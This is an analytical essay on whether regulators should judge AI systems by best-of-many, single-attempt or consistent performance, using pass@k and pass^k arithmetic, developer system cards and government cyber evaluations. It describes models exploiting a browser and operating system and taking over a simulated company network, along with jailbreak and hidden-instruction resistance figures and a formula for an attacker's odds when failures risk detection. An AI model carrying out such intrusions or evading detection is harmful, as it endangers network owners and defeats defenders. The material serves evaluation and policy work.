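# Peak versus reliable performance when judging whether AI exceeds human experts

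## The threshold and the ways to score repeated attempts

Some proposals for governing AI would restrict or forbid systems once they match or exceed human experts. To apply such a rule, a regulator has to compare a system's results with those of experts, but an AI system's results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose a system attempts a job that takes a specialist a day, starting from scratch each time, and succeeds in three of ten tries. The regulator would then have to decide whether the system is at expert level. Three successes are reason enough to worry about what it could do in the wrong hands, but an employer would not keep a specialist who failed seven times out of ten.

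An *attempt* here is one complete run of a system on a task, from instruction to final result, within a stated budget of time or money. The *success rate* is the share of attempts at one task that succeed, or the chance that a single attempt does. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a rule begins to restrict or forbid a system.

### A rule that turns on expert level

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a rule of this kind in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor yardstick because people differ enormously in any one skill, and an AI system may be far ahead of them in some skills and well behind in others. He instead uses three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can be strong in one and weak in another. A self-driving car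 is autonomous but does only one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counts as strong in intelligence but is just as narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counts as strong only in generality.

He argues that the risks are gravest when all three properties are strong, and his requirements increase with the number of strong properties. In the table, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, the usual unit for the computation used to train or run a model.

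| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus (among other things) a kill switch that nobody can remove |
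| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

If a system is already general and acts on its own, the intelligence test alone determines whether it needs registration or official approval. The test also affects liability. Aguirre wants developers of systems strong in all three properties to be liable for harm without proof of fault, but he exempts, among others, "weak" systems, meaning those roughly below expert level at their intended tasks.

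The ban in the top tier looks easier to apply, because a regulator can count computation. But he concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also weaken the proxy. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that trend held for the most capable systems, he writes, a computation limit would not stay useful for long, and rules based on risk or capability might have to replace it. The wording of the capability test would then matter more.

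Under this definition, a system has strong intelligence if it equals human experts "on the tasks for which the model performs best", and a general system has to equal them across a broad range of tasks. "Best" refers to tasks rather than attempts, and the definition doesn't specify a number of attempts, a success rate or a budget. A system that succeeds three times in ten on its best tasks might therefore pass or fail.

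Other passages of the essay support different answers. An AI system has strong autonomy if it is "able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" complex tasks with little oversight, which includes abilities that the system seldom shows. But expert-competitive AI, one level below full artificial general intelligence, would do "technical work you can count on" while "rarely (though still occasionally) making dumb mistakes". That standard allows some mistakes, but a system that succeeds three times in ten would hardly meet it. If the imaginary system is general and autonomous, it goes into RT-3 under the first passage but stays in RT-2 under the second.

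Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that an AI system's outputs contain randomness. He leaves the exact meaning of the terms in his liability scheme to standards that companies, non-profit groups and government agencies would write later. The gap is therefore natural in an essay that sets out a framework, but someone would have to fill it before the rule could bind anyone.

### Why attempts at the same task differ

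A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so in theory two attempts should be identical.

A model's score can vary between runs of the same benchmark, even when its settings stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, which ask a system to fix reported faults in real software and use automated tests to check the fix. The study varied the temperature and the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With the same scaffold and at temperature 0,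 one model solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

The computers that run a model are part of the reason it can give different answers to the same request. This happens mainly because the load on a provider's servers varies, according to a passage from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted by Willison (2025). Servers handle requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment. Rounding in the arithmetic can change with the size of the batch, so the same request may get a different answer a minute later. Another common explanation is rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. This is incomplete, according to the paper, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives the same result every time.

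The model's surroundings also cause variation between trials. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, delays, and rules for retrying or timing out as sources.

A model conditions each token on all the tokens before it, so a small early difference between attempts changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median pair diverged at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, so the lower temperature delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

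In one example, a model attempted the same task twice with the same settings, including a temperature of 0. It had to change a component of Django, a widely used web framework. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model began looking for the component by name in one attempt and checking the source code more generally in the other. In the first attempt, it then searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and found the right place, and the attempt succeeded.

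The same thing happens outside programming. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on office work in real business software. On an expense-reimbursement task, one model scored 0.80 out of 1 in one run and 0.10 in another; a second scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The differences began with choices such as which application to open first or how to read an unclear form field. A third model scored 0.10 in all three runs. It probably fails the same way each time, so further attempts would not help, and how they are counted makes little difference. The counting method matters for tasks that a system solves only some of the time.

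The models in the Django experiment and its companion runs are weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the size of these effects may be different in those systems. The mechanism should still apply, because every current language model builds on its own earlier output.

### The scores

The simplest score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Most published results are estimates of pass@1, usually rough ones, because researchers tend to run each task once and report the fraction solved.

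*Pass@k* measures peak performance as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave it the form the field now uses in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, but they credit the measure itself to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on turning pseudocode into working programs. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any sample passed its tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues note that the second figure assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks out the right sample.

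*Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") measures dependable performance as the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which AI agents handle returns, exchanges and flight changes for simulated customers under a company's rules. They thought pass@k suited tasks like programming, where tests can verify a result and more computing leads to more discoveries. Nobody filters out a customer-service agent's failures, and the agent has to treat thousands of people with the same request alike. When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k are the same number.

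For one task and independent attempts, both scores follow from the success rate, written p. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

All k succeed with probability

pass^k = p^k.

"Independent" means that no attempt uses information from an earlier one or shares a temporary fault with it, such as a server failure that spoils several runs. The formulas apply to each task separately, so if tasks differ in difficulty, one must compute each task's score before averaging.

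As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for every system that ever succeeds, and pass^k approaches zero for every system that ever fails. Whether a system meets a rule can therefore depend heavily on k, which wording such as "best of several attempts" or "consistently" leaves unspecified.

*Worst-case performance* is how well a system does on the inputs or conditions that suit it least, including those chosen by an opponent. Pass^k repeats the same task under the same conditions, so it captures only bad luck, although Bjarnason and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency, which is whether repeated runs agree, from robustness, which is how much accuracy a system loses when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in another order, or a user writes "end my plan" where the test had "cancel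 my subscription". A system could pass every time with the test's wording and fail every time with the user's, and you could not tell this from a high pass^k on the test. The paper leaves out deliberate attacks, so even its robustness scores do not cover the full worst case.

Their measure of consistent outcomes also differs from pass^k. For one task it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so it is 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails. At a success rate of 30% it is 0.16. It measures how predictable a system is, so a regulator who wants to know whether the system is dependable also needs the success rate.

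### Three successes in ten, and an expert who succeeds six times in ten

Suppose the system described at the beginning has a true success rate of 30% on the task, and an expert who gets one try succeeds 60% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

By pass@1 the system is half as good as the expert. By pass@5 it is well ahead, 83% against 60%, and it overtakes the expert as soon as it has three attempts. By pass^5 it is nowhere near: it would succeed five times in a row about once in four hundred series. The system, the task and the expert are the same throughout. (The expert has had only one try, and whether to grant more is a dispute of its own.)

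The verdict can also depend on what counts as an attempt. Aguirre describes composite systems in which a model generates several solutions to a problem, a second copy checks each one, and a third combines the results. Suppose a developer wraps the 30% system in software that runs it five times and returns a result that passes a check. If the check never errs, the wrapped system has a pass@1 of 83%. The best of five attempts by the original system is now one typical attempt by a slightly larger and more expensive system. A rule based on pass@1 would have to specify whether it applies to the model or to the whole product, and how much a single attempt may cost.

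A regulator who sees three successes in ten attempts has only a rough estimate of the true success rate. An expert with a true success rate of 60% would manage three or fewer out of ten about one time in eighteen. Chen and colleagues also warn that putting an observed rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. With an observed rate of 30%, the formulas give 83% for pass@5 and 0.2% for pass^5. Chen and colleagues instead count selections. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 of them contain none of the three successes, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231 out of 252, or 92%. The matching estimate of pass^5 is zero, because no selection of five can consist only of successes. Neither pair of estimates is a mistake, but ten attempts are few, so a verdict based on them needs a margin of error whichever score the rule adopts.

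There are three views on which score should count. The first is to judge by the best of many attempts, because a capability threshold is meant to catch what a system can do, and a single success shows that it can. The second is to judge by the typical single attempt, because that is what a user gets and how people usually measure experts. The third is to judge by dependable performance, because others rely on an expert's work without redoing it, and a system whose work can't be relied on in that way has not reached the expert's level.

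## The case for judging by the best of many attempts

The argument for scoring a system by the best of many attempts has four premises:

1. The harm or advantage at stake needs only one success.
2. Further attempts are cheap, and many can run at the same time.
3. Failed attempts cost little.
4. Whoever runs the attempts can recognise the success.

If all four conditions hold, pass@k is the relevant score, with k set to the number of attempts a determined user could make. That user keeps the one good result and discards the rest, so the failures don't affect what he ends up with.

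Capture-the-flag challenges, a type of computer security contest, satisfy all four premises. The player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Finding the flag once earns the point, wrong tries carry no penalty, ten copies of a program can work on the puzzle at once, and the flag itself proves success. Real harms fit the premises less well.

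### One success or every part

The value of some activities depends on their best result. If a drug company screens a thousand compounds and one works, it has a drug, and the other 999 only add to the cost. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni calls these strong-link problems and counts science among them, because he thinks good work moves a field forward and bad work does little damage. In a weak-link problem, such as food safety, the worst result decides the outcome.

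The economist Michael Kremer modelled the weak-link case in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product requires many tasks and one botched task can ruin it, so the workers' chances of doing their tasks well multiply. If ten workers each do their task well 90% of the time, the product is sound only 35% of the time. Firms in the model also cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Pass@k assumes instead that quantity can substitute for quality.

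Occasional brilliance is therefore worth a great deal in some settings and almost nothing in others. Suppose one system always produces work worth 60 points out of 100, while another usually produces 20 but reaches 95 one time in ten. The erratic system averages 27.5. In ten attempts at a discovery, it has a 65% chance of at least one 95-point result, which the steady system never reaches. But if each system has to make ten parts for a machine that is only as good as its worst part, the steady system's machine scores 60 and the erratic system's almost certainly scores 20. A military laboratory looking for an unknown flaw in an opponent's software would choose the erratic system, while an airline would choose the steady one for maintenance.

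Not every dangerous activity is a strong-link problem, and OpenAI thinks biological misuse mostly isn't. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, OpenAI hypothesises that a malicious user would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. It is therefore less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of its defences.

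The argument can still hold when a task takes several steps, because the user may be able to take the best of several answers at each step. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, all ten succeed about once in a thousand runs. With five tries at each step, the chance rises to 73%. But the user must be able to tell at once which of the five tries worked and lose little from the other four. That is often possible in software, but in a laboratory a single try may take weeks and use up materials, so the other premises may fail in biology as well.

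### What another attempt costs

The cost of a success should include the cost of the failed attempts. A system with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so if each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p on average. The 30% system in the earlier example needs 3.3 attempts, and the expert who succeeds 60% of the time needs 1.7. The system's successes are therefore cheaper whenever one of its attempts costs less than half as much as one of the expert's.

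Some testers already count this way. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that evaluates its models, estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For SRE-Bench, a test in which a model must work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports the best of four attempts and adds up the tokens of all four. By that measure, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems and Sol 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens.

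Software can also run its attempts side by side, so ten one-day attempts take one day, while an expert would need two working weeks. This blurs the line between one attempt and many. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and let it direct up to 64 subagents, helpers that can work at the same time. Astra took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some protections, another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, and less than 12 to break the operating system. Each of these counts as a single run, but the run could pursue dozens of lines of inquiry in parallel.

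### Best-of-many scoring in safety tests

OpenAI has scored dangerous-capability tests by the best of several attempts since at least April 2025. According to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each of more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges and recorded pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. By that measure, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI still placed o3 below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework (its rules for dangerous capabilities) calls for stronger safeguards. Higher scores from repeated attempts don't have to trigger those safeguards if the threshold takes the scoring method into account.

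The 59% score doesn't determine how often a single attempt succeeds. A single attempt would succeed about 7% of the time if all the professional challenges were equally hard for o3, and 59% of the time if o3 always solved some challenges and never solved the others. OpenAI also writes that it took the score over "the best set of rollouts" (attempts), but doesn't define the phrase there. For a challenge with one success in 16 attempts, pass@12 is 75% when averaged over all ways of choosing twelve attempts, and 100% if the chosen twelve include the success.

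OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) still uses pass@12 for the professional challenges. The table compares its rules with those in the Astra card.

| Test | Date | Attempts | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | March 2026 | 16 per challenge | pass@12 |
| Cyber range (15 simulated attacks) | March 2026 | 16 per scenario | A pass if at least one attempt succeeds |
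| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | March 2026 | 3 per task | pass@1 |
| ExploitBench (known flaws in a browser component) | September 2026 | 5 per flaw | Credit for everything that any attempt achieves |
| SRE-Bench | September 2026 | 4 per problem | pass@1 and pass@4 |

CVE-Bench is the exception because OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required consistency in operations, which lets an attacker increase the damage or avoid discovery. A model that needs many tries costs more to run and is easier to catch, because some defences are designed to detect repeated attempts. So for this part of an attack, OpenAI does not assume that failed attempts matter little to the attacker. By September it had retired both CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag challenges because its models had come too close to the maximum score.

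A rule that requires one success in 16 attempts gives unstable verdicts on weak systems. GPT-5.2-Codex passed one of the March scenarios that both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed. The newer models may be worse at it, but chance would explain the reversal just as well. A system with a true success rate of 5% passes under this rule 56% of the time.

Testers accept this noise because they want an upper bound on a system's ability. A slightly low estimate does little harm in an ordinary benchmark, which estimates what a system usually does, but a test for a dangerous ability has to support the claim that the system can't do something. In both the 2025 and the March 2026 cards, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more ability. Taking the best of several attempts raises that lower bound but doesn't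 establish an upper bound.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to an upper bound by drawing as much biology and cybersecurity ability as they could from OpenAI's gpt-oss models before the weights were released. They wanted to study the worst that could follow from the release, so their "worst-case" risk depends on the system's best performance, the opposite of the worst-case performance defined earlier. The strongest version they produced still fell short of o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. If the developers' strongest version stays under the threshold, it is more plausible that other people's versions will too.

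Repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the failures. In the 2025 card, o3 had no unaided success in 30 attempts at a simulated attack on an online retailer. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%, and at that rate twelve attempts would produce at least one success 70% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% would take 299 failures in a row. After release, thousands of users may together make far more attempts than any tester could.

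Developers deal with the remaining doubt by taking precautions unless they can rule an ability out. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity without being certain that the model had the relevant abilities, because it could not rule them out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a similar rule. The company adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and if it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its critical levels, it takes the same precautions as if the model had. Under such rules, a single genuine success counts for more than a low average. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had crossed an early-warning line but not the critical level itself.

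Tests of safeguards use the same arithmetic with the roles reversed. OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with something it should refuse, by giving an automated attacker n attempts. The model passes only if it resists all of them. The attacker's pass@n and the defender's pass^n add up to 100%, so any rise in the attacker's best-of-many score lowers the defender's dependability score by the same amount.

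On a related test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent and equally strong, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 18 tries at the older rate and 330 at the newer one. The improvement is large, but 330 tries may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can automate the attack.

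### A simulated attack on a company network

One real model resembles the imaginary system that succeeds three times in ten. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

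For a strong-link problem, the averages understate the gap between the two models. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make 220 steps, of which the three complete runs account for 96. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, barely above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the models comes from the three complete runs, the only ones that took over the network. The task is a chain in Kremer's sense, because one missing link stops the takeover, but only one run has to complete it.

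AISI tested a later version of the same model the next month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

On "The Last Ones" alone, the increase from three successes in ten attempts to six is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. If both versions had the same true success rate and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the earlier version would have three or fewer of the nine about 18% of the time. The choice of score also affects how large the change looks. The success rate per attempt rose from 30% to 60%, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts rose only from 83% to 99%, so for someone who judges by the best of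 many attempts, most of the relevant evidence was already available in April.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still gaining from extra tokens at that limit. A user with more money could therefore spend it on more attempts or longer ones. A score that fixes the budget per attempt and raises only the number of attempts, k, does not measure what longer attempts could achieve.

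The simulation differs from a real network in ways that favour the attacker. It has no active defenders, it lacks defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model is not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. The attack also begins after the intruder has gained access. AISI concludes that, once inside, the model can on its own attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The result therefore depends on the assumption that failed attempts do the attacker little harm. AISI plans further simulations with monitoring and real-time incident response, which would test that assumption.

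### When a failure can end the series

In a guarded network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then repair the flaw or shut the intruder out. Let d be the chance that a failure ends the series of attempts, and V the chance that the series ever produces a success. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but the series continues, and the attacker is back where he started, with the same chance V. Therefore

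V = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)V,

and solving for V gives

V = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts and can fail without consequence has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the series, the system's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, even with no limit on attempts.

| Success rate p | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
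|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

The column for d = 0 is pass@k with unlimited attempts, and the column for d = 100% is pass@1, so the choice between the two scores depends partly on what happens after a failure. The odds of ever succeeding, V to 1 − V, equal the odds for a single attempt divided by d. With d at 10%, retrying can therefore multiply the odds by ten at most, which raises a 30% success rate to about 81% but a 1% rate to only about 9%. In the earlier example, the 30% system still beats the expert's single try at 60% as long as fewer than about 29% of its failures end the series.

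The value of d depends more on the activity than on the system. When somebody looks for an unknown flaw in a copy of a program on his own computers, the target's owner sees nothing, so d is close to zero. Astra's work on the browser and the operating system was like this. An intrusion into a live network can be detected, but a failure may end only the attempts against that company and leave the attacker free to try the next. With p at 1% and d at 10%, an attacker who tries a hundred similar companies would expect to get into about nine. A rule meant to protect a particular power station should assume a higher d than a rule meant to prevent successful attacks on anyone.

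The available tests suggest that models are still weak at avoiding detection. One of the March scenarios temporarily locks an agent out if it triggers too many defences at once. OpenAI ran three models on it, and none succeeded in 16 attempts. The scenario may have been hard for other reasons, and all three models also failed another one. Irregular's results are stronger evidence because they measure each skill separately. On its short challenges, GPT-5.4 succeeded 88% of the time in simulated network attacks, 73% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 48% in evading detection. Six months later, OpenAI reported 100%, 100% and 52% for Astra. If the two sets of challenges are comparable, evasion, the ability that keeps d low, improved much less than the other two skills.

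The formula may underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chances. It keeps p constant, although the attacker may learn from each failure, and it keeps d constant, although defenders who have seen three failed intrusions may watch more closely for a fourth. It also assumes that attempts come one after another. If ten run at once, an alarm set off by one may stop the other nine or come too late.

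### Whether enough tries would solve anything

Critics of best-of-many scoring can object that, with enough attempts, even blind guessing gets a high pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with five options, ten random guesses will include the right answer 89% of the time. Scoring such a test by the best attempt would give almost no information about the system.

Google DeepMind avoids rewarding lucky guesses on its biology and chemistry questions. It says the testers shuffled the answer options, put each question to the model repeatedly and reported the overall share of correct answers. The repetition makes the average more precise. By contrast, a random guess has practically no chance of matching a hidden flag.

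The best of many attempts should be judged against what chance, or a person without expertise, would achieve with the same number of attempts. Suppose a system succeeds once in 16 attempts. If a non-expert would succeed 1% of the time, they would have a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so the system's result is weak evidence of special ability. If the non-expert's rate is one in ten thousand, that chance falls to 0.16%, and a single success is much stronger evidence. On AISI's network, somebody who had an even chance at each of the 32 steps would finish about once in four billion attempts, so luck of that kind is very unlikely to explain three complete runs in ten. AISI's two posts give no success rate for novices, so the best comparison in them is with earlier models, none of which had finished.

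The same comparison shows how much danger a system adds. A system that needs 100 attempts at a task adds little if a novice with ordinary tools needs 120, even though the system's pass@k is nearly 100% for large k. If the novice would need a million, the system has made a practically impossible task feasible. Google DeepMind uses this kind of comparison in its critical level for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it provides enough "uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A rule based on peak performance can also make this comparison if it specifies the group whose success rate is the baseline, along with the number of attempts and the budget.

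A success well above chance may still show a different ability from the one under test. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a known flaw. Astra failed to build a working attack from it, then recalled another published flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI cites this as a reason the scores on this test may be too high. Recalling a published flaw is as useful as discovering a new one to an attacker whose targets run outdated software. A threshold for finding unknown flaws needs a different test, and OpenAI built one from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded on it much more often than Sol.

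## The case for judging by a typical single attempt

Most people who use an AI system ask once and work with the answer they get, so pass@1 predicts how often the system will succeed for them. If a company gives a system a thousand bug reports like those in a benchmark on which its pass@1 is 60%, it can expect about 600 fixes. This holds even if some reports are far harder than others, or if one server fault spoils several attempts, because the expected total is the sum of each report's chance of being fixed. Pass@k would predict the number of fixes only if the company ran the system k times on each report and knew which result to keep.

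A developer also can't raise pass@1 by running more attempts. If a system succeeds 30% of the time, its expected average is 30% over ten runs or a hundred, and the extra runs only reduce the standard error from about 14 percentage points to 5. But the chance of at least one success rises with every run. Testers with different resources should therefore roughly agree on pass@1, though their best results may differ widely. Pass@1 also resembles an exam, which a candidate normally takes once.

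*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) measures how well AI agents fix 101 real bugs in Microsoft's business software, with automated tests to check each fix. Sun and Hansen, who work at Microsoft, ran the whole set five times and reported the mean. They left out pass@k because they think engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries eventually does. The best mean was 68.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.7% to 71.3%. The interval covers only the variation between runs on those 101 bugs, so performance on other bugs could fall outside it.

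Announcements of successes usually leave out the failures that a pass@1 score includes. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new mathematical results from Astra, which it had not yet released, and estimated that the tokens needed to find them would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 per result. But *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown saying the company had tried other major problems without success. Someone with a new problem needs to know about those failures too. In January, the mathematician Terence Tao had warned that negative results rarely get published, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. At the time, a database of AI attempts at open problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a success rate of 1% to 2%.

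### What counts as one attempt

The main difficulty with pass@1 is deciding where one attempt ends and the next begins. Even the BC-Bench rules had to settle this. Sun and Hansen treat a run that ends without a submission as a fault in the workflow and repeat it until one goes through, whereas a user whose agent hangs has lost that attempt. (Their breakdown of one configuration's 176 failures includes four timeouts, so they may not have applied the rule throughout.)

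A larger problem is that a system can make many tries inside a single attempt. In the earlier example, software that ran a 30% system five times turned pass@5 into pass@1. Reasoning models do something similar without a wrapper, since they may try and drop several approaches in their long written workings before giving the user one answer. A rule could hardly forbid this, since a mathematician may also discard twenty drafts before submitting one proof.

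First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics, shows how much a score can depend on what an attempt includes. In October it gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours each, with no human input, and expert reviewers graded the answers. Astra, queried directly, solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil is a harness, software that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls a model many times, in this case Astra. Each system submitted its answers once, so Astra's pass@1 is 70% when queried directly and 90% in the harness, at 52 times the cost. Ten problems are too few to measure the gap precisely, but First Proof also concludes that more computation can improve significantly on a single query.

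OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is even harder to count. In September the company announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time. Executives told reporters that the effort took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, said the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. However, the model was internal, and its costs are unknown.

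OpenAI also moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. It gave the agents that solution and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. This was one attempt counting by results or about 10,000 counting by agents, and neither number would help predict the result on the next problem.

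A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from an internal model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group had settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but some results are only partial progress and a group may cover several problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That average covers only the results, so it doesn't include the computing used on problems the model failed to solve.

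### A budget in place of a count

One remedy is to let developers organise an attempt as they like but limit its budget. Suppose each internal try uses c of the budget, the tries are independent, and the system always recognises a success. A budget of B then allows B/c tries, so the attempt's chance of success is pass@k with k = B/c.

At $10 a try, for example, the 30% system reaches its pass@5 of 83% on a budget of $50. It no longer matters whether the developer calls the five tries one attempt or five, because they cost $50 either way.

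The budget replaces the k in pass@k, so someone still has to choose a number, and a higher number gives a higher score. But a budget is easier to justify than a number of attempts. A regulator can set it at what an expert would charge for the same job, whereas sixteen attempts by a program that costs a few cents to run have no obvious human equivalent.

Each unit in which one could set the budget has a weakness:

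- **Time** does little to restrain a system that works in parallel. Both Astra and ProofCouncil had 24 hours, and the 100 agents on the Euler problem did about 5,000 agent-hours of work in some 50 hours.
- **Tokens** are easy to count, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, uses this unit in another benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of a million output tokens per sample and four samples per problem. The Navier–Stokes effort used as many tokens as 130,000 such samples.
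- **Money** allows comparison between models and with people, but developers set the prices and can change them. A limit of $300 also buys more computing as prices fall, so the same rule becomes stricter for developers over time.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems uses a budget of this kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult. An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The attempt ends when the system succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The system may delegate work to subagents, so it can pursue several approaches within the attempt.

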